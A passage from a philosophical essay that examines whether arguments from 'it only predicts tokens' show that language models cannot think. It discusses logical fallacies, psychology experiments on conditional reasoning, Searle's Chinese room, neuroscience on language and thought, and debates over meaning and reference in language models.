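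According to von Fintel, such conditionals usually convey the weaker claim that the result will not come about in every case. The student understands that another C will earn him nothing. Similarly, "if a system works as human thinkers do, it can think" would convey only that some things cannot think. Stones cannot, so this is true whether or not language models can think.

He suggests that full perfection arises when the conditional answers a question that calls for a complete list of sufficient conditions. If someone asks under what conditions Robin will come to the party and is told "if there is vegetarian food", they would naturally conclude that Robin will stay away if there is none. On this account, the effect of H → C would depend on the question it answers. It could easily sound like the full list in reply to "what would enable a machine to think?", but it would just mean yes in reply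 to "would a machine that worked exactly like us be able to think?"

Rips (2017), in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, reports experiments that partly support von Fintel's theory. The results fit his claim that people perfect a conditional by treating its stated condition as the only one, but not his claim that background questions trigger this inference.

The form is also persuasive because in some settings it rarely leads to a wrong conclusion. Godden and Zenker point out that the merits of such an argument depend on how far the two conditions coincide among the things under discussion, which the conditional alone doesn't settle. Their example is "if something is an orchid, then it is a plant". At an orchid show, where nearly all the plants are orchids, "it's not an orchid, so it's not a plant" will usually give the right answer, but in a forest it will usually give the wrong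 one. For most of history, only humans could discuss geometry or tax law, so everything that could do so worked as human thinkers do. People who learned to judge thinking under those conditions may carry the habit over to machines, which might think without working as human thinkers do.

### How often people accept it

Psychologists have measured how often people accept this form when they have nothing at stake. *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (2022) describes the design of Ruth Byrne's 1989 experiment, in which one group of college students read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she does not have an essay to finish. The students could conclude that she will study late, that she will not, or that she may or may not. The last answer is correct, but 46 per cent concluded that she will not.

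Two other groups read an additional conditional. One group's conditional gave another reason for studying late, such as having a textbook to read, and the other's gave a further requirement, such as the library staying open. The figures below, which *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) also reports, include answers to the corresponding modus ponens problem, in which the woman does have an essay to finish.

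| Premises about studying late | No essay, so she will not study late (invalid) | Essay, so she will study late (valid) |
|---|---|---|
| The essay conditional alone | 46% | 96% |
| With another reason for studying late | 4% | 96% |
| With a further requirement | 63% | 38% |

Almost none of the students accepted the fallacy once they had read about another reason for going to the library. This suggests that those who accepted it when given only the single conditional had not thought of an alternative. A reminder that an animal or an alien could think in its own way might help in the same way with H → C, though Byrne's experiment did not test this. In the last row, most students did not draw a valid inference, presumably because they wondered whether the library would be open, so the figures are not a reliable measure of logical skill.

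Everyday stories bring in background knowledge of this sort, so other researchers use abstract rules, such as "if a card has a T on it, it also has a 7". Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, cite earlier work in which about 55 per cent of reasoners drew the invalid inference from "not T" to "not 7". Almost everyone accepted modus ponens, but only around 60 per cent accepted modus tollens, the valid form that denying the antecedent resembles, so the two were accepted nearly equally often. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reports similar figures from a short test with only two problems of each type. Its participants answered 56 per cent of the denying-the-antecedent problems correctly, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier study, so they accepted the fallacy somewhat less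 than half the time.

Attridge and Inglis also tested whether education makes a difference. They gave English pupils aged about 16 a 32-item test, with eight problems of each type, at the beginning and end of a school year. Of those who took it both times, 44 were studying mathematics and 38 were studying English literature without mathematics. By the end of the year, the mathematics students rejected denying the antecedent significantly more often, while the literature students did not change significantly. The mathematics course did not teach conditional logic, and only one of the 929 questions in the relevant examinations contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

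The mathematics students also became more likely to reject modus tollens, which is valid, so their logic did not improve in every respect. Attridge and Inglis think the students had moved from reading "if" as "if and only if" towards treating a conditional as irrelevant whenever its "if" part is false. All the students in the study had chosen their subjects, so the results may not hold for people who study mathematics only because they have to.

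None of these participants were reasoning about machines, and a rule about letters on cards is very different from a claim about minds. The experiments make it credible that many people would accept the argument from H → C if they heard it, but provide no evidence that the critics of language models use it.

### When to charge a critic with the fallacy

The philosopher Michael Burke doubted that published arguments often commit the fallacy. Burke (1994), in *Denying the Antecedent*, searched 78 logic textbooks and three theoretical works on fallacies. Of these 81 books, 44 mentioned the fallacy, and 17 called it common or tempting or said people often confuse it with the valid forms. Most of their examples were invented. In the books and a number of articles, Burke found only nine real passages cited as instances, and he thought none could fairly be said to commit the fallacy.

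His reason was that the conditional in such a passage may not be a premise. One of his examples is "If capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified. Since it doesn't, it isn't." Read as a two-premise argument, this denies the antecedent. But the first sentence may be a preface, in which the speaker tells the audience that they would support capital punishment if it worked. The argument is then that capital punishment is not justified because it does not deter murder, with the unstated premise that it is justified only if it deters murder. This argument is valid, though many people would reject the unstated premise.

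Burke asked only for what he called fairness, which means not preferring the fallacious reading unless the evidence favours it. Small details of wording can count as evidence. The conditional can easily be a preface in "If A, then B. But not A. So, not B", but in "Not A. If A, then B. So, not B" its position shows that the writer is using it as support. Burke found the first pattern fairly common but found no real passage with the second.

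The closest example he found was a verse of St John's Gospel (8:47), in which Jesus says that whoever is of God hears God's words, and that his listeners do not hear them because they are not of God. This resembles the syllogistic version of the fallacy, but Burke argued that Jesus is trying to explain why they do not hear, not to prove that they don't. Hitchcock's *Did Jesus Commit a Fallacy?* analyses the text closely, also concludes that Jesus did not commit the fallacy, and agrees with Burke that such charges are seldom fair.

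The same distinction applies to the sentence "it can't think, because it only predicts tokens". Someone who is already sure that language models don't think may be using token prediction to explain why. That is not a fallacy, but it doesn't support the claim that the models don't think, because the speaker has already assumed it.

Godden and Walton (2004), as quoted by Godden and Zenker, object that Burke's examples contain plenty of evidence that the speakers assert the conditional they state, but that only the wish to be charitable suggests they also assert another. Jonathan Adler complained that the innocent readings appear only after someone has alleged a fallacy, and held that they must match the speaker's actual reasoning. Mark Stone calls Burke's strategy persuasive but, Godden and Zenker report, does not think it rescues the arguments, because whatever undermined the original inference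 will also undermine the premise that the charitable reader adds. For example, a real creature that thought in a way unlike ours would expose the gap in the argument from H → C and also falsify C → H. Godden and Zenker add that charity can blur a useful distinction between a complete but invalid argument with well-supported premises and a valid one with an unsupported hidden premise.

These are good objections when a speaker has stated a conditional, but the bare argument "m is a next-token predictor, so m cannot think" contains none. To find the fallacy in it, a reader has to add the premise H → C, which does not improve the inference, and then blame the author for using it. It's fairer to call the argument incomplete and ask for the missing premise.

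None of the critics asserts H → C in the passages discussed here. Harper and Chiang offer no conditional about systems that work as humans do, and Lisikh and Floridi argue by modus tollens. Their premises may be false, but these critics do not deny the antecedent.

A critic who commits the fallacy might write, "A language model does not work as we do. Anything that works as we do can think. So a language model cannot think." The conditional comes between the other premise and the conclusion, so it is hard to read as a preface. By contrast, "If it worked as we do, I'd say it could think. But it only predicts tokens, so it can't" could be a concession followed by an incomplete argument. A critic who said this would probably accept C → H if asked.

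Denying an antecedent can also be a good move in a debate. Suppose an enthusiast argues that language models think because they work as human thinkers do. A critic who answers that they don't work that way has removed the enthusiast's reason. Godden and Walton defend this use, as long as the critic concludes only that the reason has failed. Duarte d’Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, quote a passage in which Bertrand Russell does something similar. William James had argued that we ought to believe in God because otherwise we won't behave well, and Russell replied that it is very doubtful whether belief has such good effects. If Russell is right, James needs another argument, but it doesn't follow that we ought not to believe.

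In conversation, it is therefore more useful to ask the critic whether anything could think without working as we do than to accuse them of a fallacy. If they answer yes, H → C and ¬H are not enough to reach the conclusion. If they answer no, the argument is valid, and they have to defend C → H.

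## If token prediction is not enough for thought, does it follow that a predictor does not think?

A phone keyboard suggests the next word as its owner types. The program behind the suggestions is a next-token predictor, and nobody believes that it thinks, so predicting tokens is not sufficient for thinking. It is tempting to go further and argue:

Some next-token predictors do not think.
m is a next-token predictor.
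Therefore m does not think.

Both premises are true of any large language model, but the conclusion does not follow. If one of these models did think, the phone keyboard would still be a predictor that doesn't, so both premises would be true of the thinking model and the conclusion would be false.

The same form of argument also fails where nobody disputes the facts. Some things made of cells, such as mushrooms, do not think. Ada Lovelace was made of cells, but it doesn't follow that she could not think. Being made of cells is not sufficient for thinking, yet every human thinker is made of them. Lovelace's cells differed from a mushroom's in kind and in how they worked together, and the premises leave out those differences.

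The claim that token prediction is not enough for thought can be written ¬∀x (Tx → Cx), or "not every predictor thinks". The critic needs the exclusion premise, ∀x (Tx → ¬Cx), or "every predictor is a non-thinker". The two differ only in the position of the negation sign, and English sentences are often ambiguous between them. "Token prediction isn't thinking" can mean that predicting tokens does not amount to thinking, or that whatever predicts tokens is not thinking. Chopping vegetables isn't cooking in the first sense, but many people who chop vegetables are cooking.

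### The illicit minor

The step from one predictor to all of them can also take the form of a syllogism:

No phone keyboard thinks.
All phone keyboards predict tokens.
Therefore no token predictor thinks.

This has the same form as "no penguin flies; all penguins are birds; so no bird flies". Traditional logic calls the fault an illicit minor. The minor term of a syllogism is the subject of its conclusion, here "token predictors". The conclusion is about every token predictor, but the premises give information only about those that are phone keyboards. (The syllogism about humans and language models went wrong over the predicate, "things that think", and this one goes wrong over the subject.)

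We can still conclude that some token predictors do not think, just as some birds do not fly. Medieval logicians called this valid form of argument Felapton. Modern logic also requires the premise that at least one phone keyboard exists, because "all phone keyboards predict tokens" would count as true even if there were none.

More examples don't fix the argument. A critic could add old autocomplete programs and small early language models to the list of predictors that do not think, but the valid conclusion would still be only that some predictors do not think. It would cover m only if m were on the list, and whether m belongs there is the point in dispute.

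### What would close the gap

The comparison with the keyboard would be decisive if m had nothing relevant that the keyboard lacks. This suggests a stronger argument:

Everything true of m that is relevant to thinking follows from T.
C does not follow from T.
Therefore m is not C.

A property follows from T if every possible next-token predictor must have it. The argument is valid, as a short proof shows.

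Suppose that m thinks. Let G stand for everything about m that is relevant to whether it thinks, including the absence of anything that would prevent thought. Then anything else with G would also think: ∀x (Gx → Cx). By the first premise, every next-token predictor has G: ∀x (Tx → Gx). It follows that every next-token predictor thinks, or ∀x (Tx → Cx). This contradicts the second premise, which the phone keyboard shows to be true, so m does not think.

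The first premise is the weak point. People may have it in mind when they call m "just a next-token predictor", but it is a substantial claim about m that we can test by comparing two models.

Developers typically begin pretraining with a network whose weights are random numbers. This untrained network already takes in tokens and outputs a probability for each candidate, so it is T on the output reading. It spreads the probability more or less evenly over its vocabulary, which might contain 50,000 tokens. Training changes the values of the weights but not their number, the connections between them or the loop that produces the text. The table compares the untrained and trained networks, using the sentence about the first person on the Moon and the same invented probability for the trained network as before.

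| | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in tokens and outputs probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of "Neil" | About 0.00002 | 0.95 |
| Error on that token (−ln p) | About 10.8 | About 0.05 |
| Typical output | Gibberish | Sentences that bear on the question |

Everything in the last three rows depends on the values of the weights, which T does not constrain, so none of the differences between the two models follows from T. The first premise can therefore be true only if none of those differences is relevant to thinking.

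How plausible that is depends on what C stands for. If it stands for reasoning, the claim is very hard to believe, because the ability to draw correct conclusions from new facts is surely relevant to whether a system reasons, even if it doesn't settle the matter. If C stands for consciousness, a critic can more plausibly hold that better answers bring a model no closer to having experiences. Chiang argues this way when he compares a chatbot to a fictional Caesar. But the support for his verdict comes from the comparison, and "m is T" adds little to it.

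Changing the reading of T does not fix the premise. On the training reading, a network with random weights is not yet a next-token predictor, but GPT-2 and much larger base models are, and their abilities differ greatly. On the mechanism reading, the first premise is much easier to accept, but the critic must then show that m is a predictor in that sense.

Rejecting the first premise doesn't show that m thinks. A trained language model could have much that a random one lacks and still not have enough for thought.

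### Searle's axioms

The best-known argument from insufficiency in the philosophy of AI is John Searle's Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes and uses the rules to choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the people outside regard one batch as a story and another as questions about it, but his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

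The rule book stands for a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger. If Searle followed the same program by hand in Chinese, he would give the right answer without knowing that the story mentioned a hamburger.

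By 1990 he had turned the argument into a derivation from axioms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out. Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics means what they are about. In slightly simplified wording:

Programs are purely syntactic, but minds have semantic content. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

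To see why the conclusion follows, suppose running some program were sufficient for a mind. Whatever ran it would then have mental contents, by the second axiom. But the program is only syntax, by the first axiom, so some syntax would be sufficient for semantics, which contradicts the third axiom.

Searle's argument works only if the third axiom means that no syntax is ever sufficient for semantics. If it meant only that some symbol manipulation doesn't produce meaning, a sufficiently complicated program might be an exception. Searle intends the stronger claim and supports it with the Chinese room, where he says he can run "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing.

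Even then, the conclusion is only that for every program, something could run it without having a mind. Other things that run the same program might still have minds. When Searle asked whether a digital computer could think, he answered "of course, yes", because human beings think and, under some description, carry out any number of programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* likewise points out that the argument is not meant to show that no machine can think, since Searle regards brains as machines. Course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library quote his 1990 claim that if running the program is not enough for him to understand Chinese, no other digital computer understands it "solely on that basis". The word "solely" limits the claim to whether running the program is sufficient for understanding.

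But Searle also concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing. He reaches this conclusion by adding that the computer "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing". This is the first premise of the "nothing relevant but T" argument, with the man in the room in place of the keyboard. If this premise is true, his conclusion about the computer follows.

A real computer has circuits and electric currents as well as a program. Searle sets these aside because the same program could run on something without them, such as a system of water pipes. That shows that the program can run without circuits, but it doesn't show that circuits contribute nothing in a machine that has them. A program that a brain carries out could also run on water pipes, yet Searle does not infer that the brain understands nothing. He would answer that we know brains produce understanding but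 don't know that circuits do. This is a reason not to credit the computer with understanding, but it doesn't prove that the computer has none.

Searle also has a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. From this he derives that any other system that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. If "equivalent" means only "enough to cause a mind", this is trivially true and we can't use it to decide which machines qualify. If it means the specific chemistry of nerve cells, the conclusion does not follow, because brains may be one of several things that can cause minds. Searle left it as an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff might have minds.

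The most common reply to Searle is the systems reply. Its supporters grant that the man understands no Chinese, but hold that he is only one part of a larger system that does. The other parts are the rule book, his notes and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so, Searle argued, the system could not understand it either.

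That last step is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a loss-making company has a profitable division. Similarly, the system might understand Chinese even though the man who memorised it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. He suggests that the neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produce someone who understands English.

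Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, since the only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that the system understands Chinese. But someone can reject Searle's inference without claiming that, because his own failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it.

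### What the neuroscience shows about human beings

A newer version of the argument replaces programs with language. Most of its evidence comes from *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review article in *Nature* that argues language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

Some evidence against the claim that language is necessary for thought comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some of them can barely produce or understand sentences but can do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. The researchers who tested them checked that the problem was in language itself, not merely in hearing or moving the mouth.

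Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A set of areas in the left hemisphere, the language network, responds when people speak, listen, read or write. It responds little when they do mathematics or formal logic, read computer code or think about other people's minds, which activate other networks. Some deaf children spend years with little access to any language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms many aspects of their thinking, but that they can still learn mathematics and reason about how things are related. Infants and many animals also solve problems without language.

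The evidence that language is not enough for thought comes from people whose language is largely intact but whose reasoning is impaired. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often have intellectual disabilities but retain the basic ability to process word meanings and build sentences. Schizophrenia and some brain injuries can also disrupt reasoning while sparing language.

The evidence that thought does not require language is stronger than the evidence that language is not enough for thought. A person who reasons well without language shows that reasoning does not require it, at least in an adult brain. People with intact language but impaired reasoning show that the first does not guarantee the second, but they still think, so they are not examples of fluent language without any thought. A language model might be such an example, but a critic who cited one to show that models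 do not think would be assuming the conclusion.

Some linguists also dispute the *Nature* article's general picture. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves allow that researchers may yet find a kind of thinking that relies on the language network, though they know of none so far.

Even if we accept their findings in full, it doesn't follow that a fluent system cannot reason. Some people with fluent language have difficulty reasoning, but we cannot conclude from a good barrister's fluency that the barrister does too. The finding that language is not necessary for thought is even less relevant, because it concerns thinkers without language, and a language model has language.

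### The premise that a model has nothing but language

In *Large Language Mistake*, an essay for The Verge, Benjamin Riley (2025) uses the *Nature* article to argue that larger language models will not produce the general intelligence that technology executives have promised. He writes that the models "emulate the communicative function of language" and not the separate process of thinking and reasoning. He says that a person who loses language can still think, reason and fall in love, but if we take language away from a language model, "literally nothing at all" remains.

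As an argument about thinking, this comes to:

Having language is not sufficient for thinking.
A language model has nothing relevant to thinking except language.
Therefore a language model does not think.

The argument is valid, because the proof given for T also works with "has language" in place of "is a next-token predictor". Fedorenko and colleagues give some support to its first premise, but their evidence comes from patients, children and brain scans, so it cannot support the second premise, which is about machines.

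"Nothing but language" might mean that a model learned only from text, or that it takes in and produces only text. Either could be true of a particular model, but neither determines what the model computes between input and output. To put a model on the language side of the division that Fedorenko and colleagues found in the brain, Riley needs the stronger claim that its computations do only what the human language network does.

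Computer code makes that claim hard to defend. Claude repaired the code of Piper's modified game, yet the human language network is largely inactive when people understand code. Perhaps Claude did something that this network does not do, in which case it has more than language in the relevant sense. Or perhaps a machine can repair code through purely linguistic processing, though people use other parts of the brain for it. In that case, the human division between language and thought is a poor guide to what a machine can do with language. Riley could answer that Claude repaired the code without thinking, but he would need evidence about Claude to support that.

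*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley on Substack, calls his point about taking language away tautological, because taking neural activity away from a brain also leaves nothing. This is a good reply. Riley is right that a language model depends on language in a way that an adult human does not. But a thing can depend on something without consisting only of it, as a house depends on its foundations but also has walls and a roof.

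Riley is more cautious elsewhere in the essay. He imagines an enthusiast who points out that computers beat people at chess by methods unlike ours, and suggests that language models might likewise become intelligent in their own way. He answers "Maybe!" but says there is no obvious reason to expect general intelligence from training on text, and that much human knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to put into words. That is a reason to doubt that text can teach everything, but people who have never ridden a bicycle can still think. The headline of Landymore's Futurism report on the essay, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, is a much stronger claim than "Maybe!" supports.

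The Substack reply also argues that text could teach a model something about reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. If so, the reply argues, text carries traces of the structure of thought, even though the brain handles language and reasoning separately, and a system that processes text could draw inferences from those traces. This is possible, but whether any model does it is a separate question. A model might capture the information about reasoning that text carries without being able to reason.

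The reply gives the example of showing Claude a parody of a scientific paper in which "chicken" replaces every content word. Claude inferred from the layout and the remaining numbers that the original subject was probably image or video compression. This was a single conversation, and the parody is famous, so Claude may have seen discussions of it in training.

Rothschild (2024) argues more broadly in *Language and Thought* that only AI systems with extensive training on language are good at reasoning across many subjects, and that this is because language leaves out so much detail. By his figures, thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that predicts text therefore has to handle far less irrelevant detail than one that predicts video. He concludes that language models are a "possibility proof" that learning a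 language from large amounts of text can, on its own, unlock significant cognitive abilities. He leaves open how far this is true of humans.

Rothschild counts a system as reasoning if it regularly draws reasonably good inferences across many of the domains that people reason about, and not just by memorisation. A critic who means something more demanding by reasoning will not accept the proof. Rothschild's conclusion is compatible with most of what Fedorenko and colleagues found, because learning from language is different from thinking in it. They describe language as a critical source of information for learning about the world. A person who learned history from books may still reason about it after a stroke destroys their ability to read. Similarly, a model that learned only from text might have acquired nonlinguistic abilities.

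## Which added premises make the argument valid, and are they true?

A critic can complete the bare argument in two ways. One is to add the exclusion premise, ∀x (Tx → ¬Cx), which together with Tm gives ¬Cm. The other is to add a claimed necessary condition, N:

∀x (Cx → Nx)
¬Nm
Therefore ¬Cm.

The version with N is a modus tollens that doesn't mention token prediction, but it is connected to the exclusion premise. The natural way to defend that premise is to find an N that thinking requires and every next-token predictor lacks. If ∀x (Cx → Nx) and ∀x (Tx → ¬Nx) are both true, then any next-token predictor lacks N and so cannot think. Without such an N, the exclusion premise is asserted without an argument for it.

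A reader's comment on a student essay uses both premises. The essay, jacktlab's *If AI isn't "thinking," neither is your little brother*, asks sceptics for necessary conditions for thinking that every child meets and every language model fails. The reader replied that developers build the models in a way fundamentally different from anything like thinking, whereas humans take in reasons, weigh them and decide. The first claim restates the exclusion premise, and the second offers weighing reasons as N. The reader appeals to introspection, which may show people that they weigh reasons but cannot show whether a language model does.

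The essay's requirement is slightly too strong, since a critic of one model needs only a condition N that this model fails. But the essay is right that every undisputed thinker must meet N. The ability to analyse Plato cannot be N, because many children who cannot read still think.

### What could support the exclusion premise

The output reading offers no support, because the room of typists is a next-token predictor in which thinking produces every prediction.

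On the training reading, the premise is that nothing can think if its makers optimised it to predict text. Suppose a factory fault produced a chip with exactly m's weights. The chip would not be a next-token predictor on this reading, because nobody trained it, so the premise would leave open whether it can think. Yet it would reach the same answers as m by the same steps. The critic has to explain how the history of the weights could by itself affect whether something can think.

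This looks hopeless for reasoning, since m and the chip draw the same conclusions from the same information. It is more plausible for meaning. A dent that the wind makes in the sand is not a footprint, even if it looks like one, and perhaps the chip's word "Paris" would not be about Paris. But then history is a reason to deny meaning to the chip's words, not to those of m, which at least learned from text that people wrote about the city.

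On the mechanism reading, "m is T" means that m matches word statistics and represents nothing about what the words stand for. The exclusion premise is then plausible for understanding, but only because anything that is T lacks, by definition, something that understanding seems to require. This is the modus tollens argument with the lack of N included in the meaning of "predictor". The critic still has to show that m lacks N, and the relevant evidence includes experiments on planning and world models inside language models.

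### A substitution test

We can test whether an argument of this kind depends on token prediction by changing the system and asking whether the critic's verdict would change too. Suppose a diffusion language model, which starts from noise or blanks and revises many positions at once, wrote the same text as m. Or suppose m still predicted tokens, but some of them were commands to the motors of a robot with cameras.

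If the critic's reason applies equally to the diffusion model, the reason isn't about producing one token after another. If the robot would satisfy the critic, a next-token predictor can have N. In either case, the argument is about something else, such as m's data, its lack of a body or its history. However, a diffusion model also learns by filling in text, so a critic who objects to learning from prediction could consistently reject both kinds of model.

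### Communicative intention and contact with the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use it to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. To understand e is to work out i from it. With "understands language" for C, their argument runs:

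Whatever understands language has learned how expressions relate to intents.
Nothing can learn this from form alone.
m learned from form alone.
Therefore m does not understand language.

They illustrate it with an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It manages small talk. When the other islander explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which it has seen used before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what the words stand for, so it cannot help.

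Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 was a weak model, so its reply is little evidence about the principle. A better illustration is their example of a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but with no data on what any of them does when it runs. Asking this model to run a program seems unfair. Bender and Koller agree, and say the reason is that the training data lack the necessary information.

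They also draw on research with children. English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This suggests that infants need interaction to learn language. The finding would show that machines need it too only if machines had to learn as infants do.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from links to things. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although none exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or be too small to see, so the term doesn't get its meaning from what some stamps look like. Piantadosi and Hill hold a version of conceptual role theory, on which the meaning depends mostly on how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery.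 Text contains a great deal of information about such relations, so on their view the octopus may have much of the meaning of "coconut", though it lacks some of it, including what coconuts look like.

They conclude that nobody can determine what a system means from its architecture, training data or objective, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This is slightly too strong, since a model can hardly have learned the role of a word that never appeared in its training data. But it is a good reply to anyone who infers a lack of meaning from token prediction alone. Their own case for meaning in language models relies partly on evidence that the models represent similarities between words much as people do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inferences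 and to how concepts combine. A model could represent "stamp" as similar to "letter" and still draw the wrong conclusions about both.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires contact with the thing referred to. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke does refer to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Language models also get their words from text with such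 a history, so their input is more than bare form.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant way, so they do not claim to have proved that its words refer. They also say their question, whether a model's words refer to things, differs from Bender and Koller's, which is whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. A name on a photocopy refers to someone even though the photocopier doesn't understand it. So their reply, even if correct, would not show that m understands anything.

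According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed in 2022, when Bender and Koller's argument was fairly new, agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The weakest premise today is that m learned from form alone. Developers now train many chatbots on images as well as text. When they reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, the model also gets information about what programs do, which the model in the Java example lacked. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not apply to a system trained on data that pair form with something else, and that such a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent people's intents.

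Bender and Koller's argument depends on the data a system is trained on, and hardly at all on whether the system predicts tokens. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, "sequentially or not", so their argument also covers the diffusion model. It might not cover the robot, because m could learn which things people call coconuts while still predicting tokens.

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, applied the condition to the model's own intentions. Bender told the University of Washington's news service that a language model produces seemingly coherent text but "has no communicative intent". The paper's reason is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine cannot do so (quoted in Grzankowski and colleagues, *Deflating Deflationism*).

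Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's states of mind because this helps it predict what they write. They think this is especially likely when developers tune a model on human preferences, since the rewards then depend on an estimate of what people want. This is a reason to doubt that the models lack any representation of the reader's mind. But a spy may know what someone is thinking and have no wish to talk to them, so it isn't yet a reason to believe that the models intend to tell the reader anything.

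### The intentions that fix meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a more detailed argument from intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that what a sentence means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, that language models cannot have the right kind of intentions, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean a cricket bat, and on that interpretation what she said is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention fixes the meaning of "bat". They extend the point to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and then to all language. Any string of sounds or marks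 could belong to many possible languages, so something about the speaker must settle which conventions apply.

The intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words. In their example, Sita has two concepts she expresses with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

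They give several reasons to deny that language models have even this much:

- Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens for efficiency, and the tokens often do not match units of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket.
- The same kind of network can learn from proteins, images or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors (the lists of numbers it computes with) records that they stand for language.
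- Developers train the models to predict tokens "from start to finish", so any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical relations between tokens.
- The program draws each token partly at random, so the same question can receive inconsistent answers.

The point about "bat" is true of the number that enters the network. Inside a transformer, the usual design for a language model, each layer adds information from the surrounding tokens, so the vector for "bat" is different after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these vectors, too, are open to many interpretations. But so are patterns of activity in Sita's brain, and on their account she has concepts because her internal states correspond systematically to words and explain what she says. We need experiments to find out whether a model's internal states do the same.

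The claim about training is out of date if "from start to finish" includes reinforcement learning. One can easily remove the randomness by always choosing the most probable token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would hardly accept that this makes the outputs meaningful, so random choice cannot be essential to their case.

They also answer the replies about reference and conceptual role. Against Mandelkern and Linzen, they cite Saul Kripke's view that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. If I like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention, if lightweight, may be necessary, as long as we do not demand more of a machine than of a child. The dispute therefore depends on whether the models can have such intentions.

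One objection to Piantadosi and Hill is that a pattern of use doesn't determine what it is about. A model might use "and" exactly as logic requires, but some electrical circuits follow the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high. The pattern alone doesn't settle whether it concerns statements or voltages. The objection is right about a single word, but a pattern that covers a whole language fits far fewer things, though perhaps still more than one.

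Even if their argument succeeds, its conclusion is about outputs, so a critic needs another premise to reach a conclusion about thought. That premise can't be that anything that thinks produces meaningful words, because dogs think without doing so. A more promising option is to use the claim about implicit attitudes directly: if m has no concepts and no beliefs about bats, then it has no thoughts about bats. The critic then no longer needs the premise about what fixes the meaning of a sentence, and the argument depends on the reasons for denying that language models have concepts and beliefs.

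Prediction matters more here than in Bender and Koller's argument because it provides one of those reasons. Producing tokens in order provides none of them, and the other reasons would apply just as well to a diffusion model that used the same token numbers and some randomness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably not be satisfied by the robot either, because a program would also have to turn the robot's camera images into vectors, and they doubt that a network can represent what its vectors encode. Their argument is mainly about how the machine encodes information.

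### A body or a living organism

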